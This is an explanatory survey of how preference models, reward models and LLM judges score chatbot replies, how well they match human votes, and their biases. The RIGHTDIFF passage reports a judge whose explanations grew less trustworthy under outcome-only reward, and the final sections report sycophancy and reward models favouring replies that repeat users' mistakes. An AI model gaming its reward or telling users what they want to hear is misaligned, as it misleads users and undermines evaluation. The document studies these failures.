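The team added a distractor, a random reply from another conversation, to each training comparison. The real candidates were all written for the same conversation, so a model trained only on choices between them may learn little about staying on topic. If the chosen reply scores 1.2, another candidate 0.2 and the distractor −2, the chosen reply has a probability of 0.71. If the distractor also scored 1.2, that probability would fall to 0.42 and the loss would rise from 0.34 to 0.86. Because training reduces the loss, it pushes down the scores of irrelevant replies.

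Raters could also say that all the replies were bad, and training then pushed those replies' scores below zero. This partly restores the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out, since a negative score now suggests that the reply is poor in itself.

Glaese and colleagues used a second model, alongside the preference model, to judge harmlessness. They wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In a separate task, raters got one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then reported whether they had succeeded. The team trained the second model on these reports. It reads a conversation and a rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule at any point.

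There were several reasons for the split:

- Raters can judge a specific rule more easily than a vague idea of harm, and the results show developers which rules the chatbot breaks.
- Many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it.
- A choice between two replies can't reveal that both break a rule.
- Preference and rule-following can conflict. When the team trained a chatbot to maximise the preference score alone, people liked its replies more, but it broke more rules.

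The last finding matches the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Bai and colleagues found, although they trained a single model on both kinds of data.

The two models still have to produce one decision. One version of Sparrow generates eight replies and shows the user the one with the highest combined score:

combined score = e^r / (e^r + e^m) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score on a validation set, and qᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the qᵢ.

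The n-th root considerably reduces how far one rule can pull down the product. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of keeping one of 23 rules and is certain to keep the other 22. Its second factor is still 0.82. If its preference score is one point above average, its combined score is 0.73 × 0.82, or 0.60, which is higher than the 0.50 of an average reply that keeps every rule.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It remained vulnerable on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Web searches often turned up convincing support for bad answers, and the team had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. A separate model for rules is therefore limited by the examples people are willing to produce for it.

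### Judges that compare replies and give reasons

Sparrow's preference model gives no explanation for its scores. An alternative is to show a language model both replies and have it write an assessment before naming a winner. If the model is capable enough, a prompt may be sufficient. A typical prompt lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, followed by instructions to compare the replies briefly and finish with "A" or "B". This is a pairwise LLM judge, and it needs no preference data.

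The order of the replies can affect a pairwise judge's verdict, so researchers often run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Pairwise judging also takes more runs. A model that scores replies separately needs eight runs to rank eight replies, while a pairwise judge needs 28 to compare every pair, or 56 with both orders.

A generative reward model also writes before it judges, but developers train it on preference data. The model in *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, works through four steps in a single text. It lists the differences between the replies and marks each as material or superficial, turns the material ones into criteria, judges both replies on each criterion, and picks a winner. If one reply gets a date wrong and the other has more bullet points, only the date should normally count.

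The training data started as about 109,000 preference pairs on general conversation, mathematics and code. A much larger language model wrote a four-step assessment of each pair, and the team kept the assessments whose final choice matched the recorded one. While writing the criteria, the larger model could see the list of differences between the replies but not the replies, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a first impression.

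After learning to imitate 50,000 of these assessments, the model trained on 5,000 more pairs with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the model picked the right reply, its reward depended on how many of the differences in the reference assessment it had found. Otherwise, the reward was zero.

When the team left out the second condition and rewarded only the correct choice, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench, a test of pairs with a known better reply. But the share of correct choices with the wrong reasons also rose, from 11.5% to 21.6%, and accuracy fell on RM-Bench, a harder test in which style can be misleading. With the full reward, the share with wrong reasons was 5.1% and accuracy improved on both tests. Another language model decided which reasons were wrong, so these shares are approximate, but they show that a judge can become more accurate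 while its explanations become less trustworthy.

Writing reasons didn't make the model better at everything. ArmoRM, an older model that outputs only scores, did better on RewardBench (90.4% against 86.1%) but much worse on RM-Bench (67.7% against 76.1%). RIGHTDIFF had a higher average than the prompted judges, but the strongest of those was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this is weak evidence about how it compares with the best judges available now. A generative model also takes longer because it writes out a full assessment for every pair.

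### Scoring whole conversations

Most preference data compare two final replies to the same conversation. A model trained on them may therefore learn little about faults that develop over several turns. Asking people to compare whole conversations would help, but reading them takes much longer than reading two replies. Two recent projects used language models to produce the data instead.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, generated pairs of conversations in which one should be worse throughout. They took the opening of an existing conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice for up to five turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In one version, the assistant answered normally. In the other, it made up a slightly different question at each turn and answered that instead. If the user asked how to store fresh basil, the assistant might give a fluent explanation of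 how to dry it.

The team added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a model with the Bradley-Terry loss to give each conversation a single score. They then used the model to choose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the resulting conversations above those produced using a model trained only on the ordinary pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

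The model that wrote the extra training data also judged the conversations, with no human judges, so it may have favoured conversations similar to its own. Both preference models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with less data went through it about 2.2 times and the other about 1.5 times. Part of the improvement could come from less repetition rather than from the contrast between whole conversations.

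Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, had five LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compare about 11,000 pairs of conversations. The judges chose the better conversation overall and on ten separate qualities, or called it a tie. The evaluator trained on these verdicts, MTDEval, assumes that a conversation's quality varies randomly around its score f, following a normal distribution:

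P(B better than A) = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the quality, not the sigmoid. This is Thurstone's model, which is closely related to Bradley-Terry. With σ = 1, a score difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.73 under Bradley-Terry.

Judges sometimes disagree, so the training also estimates how reliable each one is. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the first picks B while the second picks A. If B is really better, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. If A is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. Without other evidence, B is therefore six times as likely as A to be the better conversation, although a simple vote would be a tie.

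MTDEval predicted human choices better than most other open models of its size and about as well as the prompted judges on several tests. It scored a conversation in 0.10 seconds, while similar-sized models that write out an answer took at least 0.37 seconds. But it learned from language models rather than from human choices, so it isn't strictly a preference model. Estimating each judge's reliability can reduce the influence of one that often disagrees with the others, but it can't correct a mistake that all five make, because the training data would show only agreement.

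### From scores to a comparison of chatbots

Developers usually want to know which chatbot is better, so they have to combine many scores. Suppose chatbots X and Y answer the same three messages:

| Message | Score of X | Score of Y | P(X preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.67 | 0.44 |

Y has the higher mean score, but X has a win rate of 67% because its reply scores higher on two of the three messages. The average predicted probability that X wins is 44%, which again favours Y. All three results are correct. The mean and the win rate disagree because one very large difference can strongly affect the mean, while the win rate counts every win equally, however large or small the margin.

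Comparing two chatbots by their mean scores is sound only if both answer the same messages, because the arbitrary constant in the scores for each message then cancels out. If the chatbots talk to different groups of users, a higher mean may only show that one group asked questions that tend to get higher scores.

A win rate also depends on the opponents. In Sparrow's evaluation, for example, people chose among a reply from the chatbot being tested and one from each of two baseline chatbots. A chatbot as good as the others would win about 33% of the time, not 50%.

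When there are many chatbots, developers often convert wins and losses into Elo-style ratings, named after the system used in chess. Each chatbot has one rating R, and

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(Y) − R(X)) / 400))

Elo ratings also use the Bradley-Terry model, but they score each chatbot instead of each reply, and a difference of 1 on the earlier scale equals about 174 Elo points. The main benefit is that people don't have to compare every pair of chatbots. If X beats Y two times out of three, X should be about 120 points ahead. If Y beats Z equally often, X should be 240 points ahead of Z and beat it 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

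### What a single number can't represent

That prediction assumes preferences are transitive, meaning that if people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z. But preferences across a group can form a cycle, even if each person is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three replies from best to worst as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

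Suppose people prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 67% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). The best a Bradley-Terry model can do is give all three replies the same score and predict 50% for each pair. A larger model or more data won't solve this, because the problem is in the formula.

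Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a General Preference Model that gives each reply a vector v instead of a number. In the simplest version, the vector has two components, and the model replaces the difference in scores with

s(A over B) = v₁(A) × v₂(B) − v₂(A) × v₁(B)

The probability that people prefer A is again the sigmoid of s. If the three replies are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, the formula gives 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Each reply therefore beats the next with a probability of 0.70, which forms a cycle. If v₂ is 1 for every reply, the formula becomes v₁(A) − v₁(B), which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The model still needs only one run per reply, whereas a pairwise judge, which can also represent cycles, must be run on every pair.

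To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets to contain cycles involving qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the choices in each, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The result confirms that the model can represent cycles, but it does not show how common they are in people's real choices.

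The improvement on ordinary data depended on the underlying language model. On RewardBench, the best version raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a language model of 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. The team also used both kinds of preference model to train chatbots, and GPT-4 Turbo judged their replies. With the smaller preference models and the team's own training method, the final chatbot trained on vectors won 48% of its comparisons, compared with 44% for the one trained on single scores. But it also wrote longer replies, and after an adjustment for length its win rate was 38%, compared with 42% for the other.

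## How closely do preference models agree with people?

A preference model can disagree with people about many individual replies and still rank chatbots much as they do. In a large 2024 test, the best evaluators matched only about two thirds of people's votes but ranked the chatbots almost exactly as people did.

### Votes and rankings on Chatbot Arena

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores a chatbot's replies during training. The benchmark uses 16,038 votes, cast by 6,120 people on 20 chatbots. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user writes a message, reads replies from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for the better one or for a tie.

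Just over half the messages are in English. The team sampled the chatbots about equally often, so each one appears in roughly 1,600 comparisons. They removed conversations that an automatic filter flagged as harmful, so the data provide little evidence of how evaluators handle dangerous requests.

The table shows some of the results. The accuracy figures leave out comparisons that ended in a tie.

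| Evaluator | Votes matched | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Several LLM judges combined | 68.6% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B, the best trained reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| A rule that picks the longer reply | 59.8% | 0.34 |
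| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The prompted judges did slightly better than the best trained reward model, but their results depended on the prompt. With a different prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 65.3% of the votes and its ranking correlation fell to 0.85. The combined judges did best on mathematical questions, where they matched 73.6% of the votes, perhaps because one of the two answers is more often wrong.

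The high correlations between rankings should be read with some caution, because the 20 chatbots varied widely in quality, from GPT-4o to a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Developers have also replaced nearly all of these chatbots and evaluators since 2024.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their announcement of the benchmark, Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may matter more for choosing between individual replies, as in training, while the ranking correlation may matter more for comparing chatbots.

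### Why noisy verdicts can give the right order

Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge matches each vote with a probability of 0.67, whichever chatbot the person chose. The judge picks A when it matches a vote for A or misses a vote for B:

0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 0.534

The judge therefore reports that A wins 53.4% of the time. The order is right, but A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 3.4. In general,

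judge's lead = (2 × accuracy − 1) × human lead

so a judge with 67% accuracy keeps about a third of the real margin.

A smaller margin is harder to distinguish from chance. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 points, and B would come out ahead roughly a quarter of the time with the judge but only about 2% of the time with human votes. Matching the reliability of 100 human votes takes around 900 judge comparisons, which have to come from new conversations, not repeated runs on the same replies.

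The judge's win rate also isn't an estimate of the human win rate. A developer who knows that the judge is 67% accurate could divide the 3.4-point lead by 0.34 to recover the original 10 points, but only if the judge is equally accurate on votes for A and votes for B.

### Errors that favour one chatbot

That condition fails in the next table. All three judges match 67% of the votes, and people still prefer A 60% of the time.

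| Votes for A matched | Votes for B matched | All votes matched | Win rate the judge reports for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 53.4% |
| 75% | 55% | 67% | 63% |
| 55% | 85% | 67% | 39% |

The third judge favours B and gets the order wrong. More comparisons would only make the wrong result look more certain. A smaller bias would also reverse the order. At the same overall accuracy, this happens once the judge matches fewer than about 64% of the votes for A and more than about 71% of those for B.

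The opposite bias helps the ranking. A judge that always chose chatbot A, whatever the replies, would match only 60% of the votes but rank A first every time. It would be useless for deciding which of two particular replies is better.

Something like this may explain why Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had a ranking correlation of 0.95 on PPE despite matching only 56.6% of the votes. If its errors had been symmetric, a human preference of 60% would have shrunk to 51.3%. That 1.3-point lead is about the same as the standard error for 1,600 comparisons, so closely matched chatbots should often have swapped places in the ranking. More likely, the model tended to give higher scores to the chatbots that people favoured overall, even on pairs where the voter had chosen the other reply.

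### A preference model against a single quality

The rule that picks the longer reply measures only length, but it matched 59.8% of the votes used to test the preference models, a higher share than two of the reward models in the table did. Arena users therefore tend to choose longer replies, either for their length or for something that goes along with it.

The rule was much worse at ranking chatbots, with a correlation of 0.34. This makes sense because some chatbots usually write more than others, and the rule repeatedly scores them higher for it.

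Some evaluators may have relied on length too. When Frick and colleagues considered only comparisons where people chose the shorter reply, GPT-4o matched 52.7% of the votes, barely better than chance. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because any evaluator that makes sensible use of length will do worse when people prefer the shorter reply. But the drop varied between evaluators, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the weaker models overall, matched 62.7%.

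Because the votes are public, anyone can run an entailment or coherence score on the same pairs and check whether it beats the length rule's 59.8%.

Researchers can also test how much information a preference model contains about coherence. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to predict people's labels for six qualities from the internal representation that a reward model uses to compute its score. If the classifier predicts the labels for a quality well, the representation contains information about that quality.

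Using a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B gave 69.9% accuracy in judging whether a reply was coherent, compared with 67.0% using the original Llama model. For harmlessness, the figures were 90.9% and 80.4%. Training on preferences apparently added much more information about harm than about coherence.

These accuracies are hard to interpret if one label is much more common than the other. Five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which is what we would see if their classifiers nearly always gave the same answer. The test also doesn't show whether a reward model uses the information when it scores a reply, so it can't replace comparing reward models with a coherence metric on human votes.

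### Chatbots that reward models overrate

In the DSTC12 rating task, every automatic metric scored Mistral higher than the students did. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error in reward models. It used five reward models to score many chatbots' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and compared each chatbot's average score with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

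The scores and ratings had a strong positive correlation for all five reward models, but some chatbots scored far higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 that researchers had trained further on preference data. It sometimes outscored chatbots that Arena users considered much better.

Zhu and colleagues measure the size of the error by comparing two win rates against another chatbot:

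mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

P is the win rate implied by the Elo ratings, and P̂ is the win rate implied by the reward model's scores. Against GPT-4o mini, the Gemma model's mismatch was 0.64 with one Skywork reward model, between 0.51 and 0.55 with three others, and 0.16 with the fifth.

The denominator is always at least 0.5, so a mismatch of 0.64 means the two win rates differed by at least 32 percentage points. For example, if the Elo ratings implied a 40% win rate for the Gemma model, the reward model would have given it 78%. AlpacaEval's questions differ from the messages people send on the Arena, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

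The overrated chatbots had all been trained on preferences, and Zhu and colleagues suspect this causes the bias. To correct it, they adjust all the Gemma model's scores by the same amount, chosen so that its average win rate matches the one from the Arena. They then use the adjusted scores to pick the winning reply in each of 20,000 new pairs, and train the reward model on those results.

After this training, the Skywork model's accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same pairs without the correction raised it only to 68.9%, so the extra data alone didn't produce the gain. The overall average of the reward model with the smallest mismatch fell from 66.3% to 66.0%.

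The method needs the overrated chatbot's Arena rating, which comes from human votes. A developer whose new chatbot has no votes can't tell whether a high score reflects quality or this kind of bias.

### How often do two people agree?

Whether a match rate of 67% is poor depends on how much people disagree with one another. In the simple model of the previous sections, with noisy raters, even an ideal metric for just one of three parts of preference would do about as well.

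Agreement between people is often treated as the ceiling for an evaluator, but the real ceiling can be higher. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Two people chosen at random agree with a probability of

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

An evaluator that always picks A matches a random person 80% of the time. It does better than a second person would because it never takes the minority view. If g is the average rate at which two people agree, the best possible accuracy lies somewhere between

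g and (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2.

It is at the upper end if people are divided to the same degree on every pair, and at the lower end if they are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

The best-known estimate of g comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that two people agreed on about 81% of comparisons when ties were left out. This puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, which is within that range, so the result doesn't mean it judged better than people did.

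We can't simply apply this ceiling to PPE. The six chatbots in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, so many of the choices were easy. Frick and colleagues chose chatbots that would be harder to tell apart. Each Arena comparison also has only one voter, so we can't tell from the votes how often a second person would have agreed.

Agreement figures for later datasets can be misleadingly high. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared the two replies in each of 40,476 pairs, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The weighted kappa was 0.89, which would normally indicate excellent agreement.

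But Wang and colleagues calculated kappa after cleaning the data. For each pair, they kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five people give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Two of them prefer the first reply, but the cleaned data include only 1, 2 and 3, which all favour the second. This is a reasonable way to produce clean training data, but the resulting kappa doesn't show how often two people agree.

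In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of replies. They agreed on which reply was better only 62.1% of the time, but they agreed 92.3% of the time on individual qualities, such as which reply was more specific. The team had picked nearly all the pairs from cases where LLM judges disagreed, so the 62.1% isn't a general estimate of agreement. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that people can see the same differences between two replies and prefer different ones.

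The same was true of the judges. In one comparison of two home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

The judges' results also suggest that an accuracy in the sixties is not the ceiling. Cao and colleagues ran 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs from 17 datasets, including Arena and PPE votes. On average, the judges agreed with the recorded choices 66.5% of the time. The team then had each judge compare the replies on 87 qualities, and used part of each dataset to fit weights for those qualities. On the remaining pairs, agreement rose to 72.0%, although the judges' comparisons on the individual qualities hadn't changed.

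At least some of the original disagreement was therefore not noise in the human choices. Fine-tuning on the full training data worked even better for three of the four judges tested, and raised one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, from 70.8% to 75.7%. Part of these gains may come from learning patterns specific to a particular dataset. For example, the preferred replies tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another.

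The 66.5% is an average over judges of very different sizes, and some of the datasets take their labels from other AI models or from answer keys. We therefore can't use it to judge whether agreement with Arena votes has improved since 2024.

### Newer benchmarks

Scores on some recent benchmarks are much higher than on PPE, mainly because those benchmarks measure something else. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator usually has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, scored 84.1%. If its errors on the three bad replies were independent, it would choose correctly between a good reply and a bad one about 94% of the time.

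Most of the questions test whether a reply is correct, safe or on topic, and the labels don't come from users' votes. A typical instruction is to answer without using the letter "u", which a program can check. Even the best model scored only 66.3% on this type of question. For factual questions, two language models judged which replies were accurate, so an evaluator that made the same mistakes as them could be marked correct.

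Reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier reward models. JudgeBench also tests correctness. These results show progress at recognising good answers, but a reward model could improve on both tests without predicting any better which of two correct answers a person would prefer.

In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages, choosing one reply or a tie for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of 12 LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of these choices. The best PPE result is almost identical, but the two aren't comparable because PPE excluded ties and asked only for an overall preference.

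Ties make the PRIMEAPE figure less impressive than it looks. Annotators called a tie in 94.6% of the safety comparisons, and a baseline that always gave the most common label reached 66.0% accuracy across the benchmark. None of the other 11 judges beat that baseline. Accuracy is only a partial measure, since nine judges were better than the baseline at distinguishing the three possible answers, but they called far fewer ties than people did.

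The PRIMEAPE results also show why combining judges may not help much. The five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than they agreed with people (kappa 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same answer and the annotator gave a different one. A majority vote among them did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. On PPE, combining judges raised accuracy by less than one point over GPT-4o.

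Only one person labelled each PRIMEAPE pair, though a second person reviewed the label. Some of the unanimous "errors" may therefore be pairs on which most people would have agreed with the judges.

These benchmarks compare single replies, whereas *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole conversations. A language model writes two conversations about the same document and plants one flaw in one of them, such as a contradiction of an earlier answer or a forgotten instruction. A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw.

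No human votes are involved, so a high score shows that a judge can find faults, not that it can predict which conversation people would prefer. The researchers checked 120 pairs themselves and found 17 that were ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among those hardest for the judges. They removed these pairs, along with the hardest 5% of the rest.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 21 judges and GPT-5.5 second, but GPT-5.5 had written and checked the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini stayed first, and the order of the judges other than GPT-5.5 and Opus hardly changed. The ranking therefore seems fairly reliable for judges that had no part in writing the test, but it probably places the model that wrote the test too high.

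## What goes wrong when the score is biased or optimised?

LLM judges and reward models make some consistent errors, such as scoring replies higher just for being longer, and averaging over many comparisons doesn't remove these errors. Training a chatbot on the score makes the problem worse, because it pushes the chatbot towards anything that raises the score, including replies that score well only because of the evaluator's errors.

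### Length

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured length bias by asking chatbots to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, so the baseline has a win rate of 50% against itself. Asking it for detail raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

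To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(chatbot wins) = σ(model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction)

The model term is the chatbot's general strength compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term divides the length difference by its standard deviation s, and φ is the weight the judge gives it. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both sets of answers had been equally long.

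| Chatbot | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral, but the older GPT-4 could still gain 12 points by writing more, down from 14 before the correction. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. Across 38 chatbots, the correction raised the correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions alone could still shift the corrected win rate of a version of Llama 3 8B between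 23% and 29%.

People choose longer replies outside Chatbot Arena too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on users' votes. A reply 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. An evaluator that ignored length would therefore probably match people less well. The errors to look for are giving length more weight than people do and rewarding words that add nothing.

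Recent measurements of LLM judges disagree about how much verbosity bias remains. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, but the paper warns against applying this result to other tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding by having judges compare an answer with an expanded version of it. Three of its five judges favoured the padded version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the original (−0.12). These four judges could usually recognise when an answer had been cut short, so the three biased judges were not judging by length alone.

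Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models compare a wrong answer to a school maths problem with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy, whereas several newer models chose it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

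Fein and colleagues corrected both errors inside the reward model. They averaged its internal representations of wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a vector p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation h of each new reply before the model scored it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This significantly reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

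### Formatting and tone

Presentation affects the Chatbot Arena ranking too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind the Arena, adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of each reply and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For ratings R,

P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B) + Σ γᵢzᵢ)

where zᵢ is the normalised difference between the replies on feature i, and γᵢ is the effect of that feature on votes. Before normalising, the team divides each difference by the two replies' total. A reply of 500 tokens therefore counts as about the same length as one of 520, while 20 and 40 are far apart.

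Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it only to 51%. When the team left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists was therefore due to long replies containing more of them.

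With all four features in the model, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes don't prove that style caused the original rankings. Answers that explain their reasoning may be both longer and more often correct, in which case the correction wrongly attributes some of the benefit of being correct to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials to settle it.

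There is also no complete list of style features. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone to the list, and found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Scale AI found that users favoured replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. The effects of style vary with the task, too. Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

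LLM judges can give style even more weight. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that they put it above factual accuracy and safety. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant preference for certain formats.

### The order of the replies

Running a pairwise judge in both orders and averaging the results cancels out a bias towards the first reply. For example, if the judge chooses reply A 70% of the time when A is first and 50% when A is second, the average is 60%. But a judge that always chose the first reply would average 50% for every pair, which favours neither reply but doesn't show which is better.

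This bias now seems to be small in the best judges. *Reliability without Validity* reports an average of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, where zero means no bias. Judging each pair in both orders is still worthwhile when chatbots are closely matched, since a small bias can decide which one comes out ahead.

Most reward models score each reply separately, so they cannot favour a reply for being shown first. But Fein and colleagues found that the order of answers within a text, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, affected the scores. Removing a single direction from the model's internal representation also reduced this bias.

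### A judge's liking for its own output

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Testing for this requires comparing its choices with human votes on the same pairs, because a high win rate for its own replies may only mean that they are better. If people prefer a model's replies 55% of the time and the model itself prefers them 65% of the time, there is a 10-point gap to explain. If judges from other developers also prefer them 65% of the time, the cause is probably something all the judges favour, such as length.

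In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own replies one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They considered the data too limited to establish a bias.

Fein and colleagues found a related bias in reward models built on language models. All five of theirs scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the style of particular language models. Unlike the length bias, this bias was hard to correct by removing a single direction, probably because a model's style combines many features.

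The usual remedy is to use a judge from another developer, or several judges. This helps only if the judges' preferences differ, and the PRIMEAPE results suggest that they are often similar.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for it by asking chatbots for feedback on a text and sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked it. The feedback became more positive or negative to match, although the text was the same. They also found that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Sycophancy is therefore harder to correct than position bias, because human preference data can contain the same error.

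*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the bias in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On a significant share of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. Training a chatbot on those scores would reward it for repeating the user's error.

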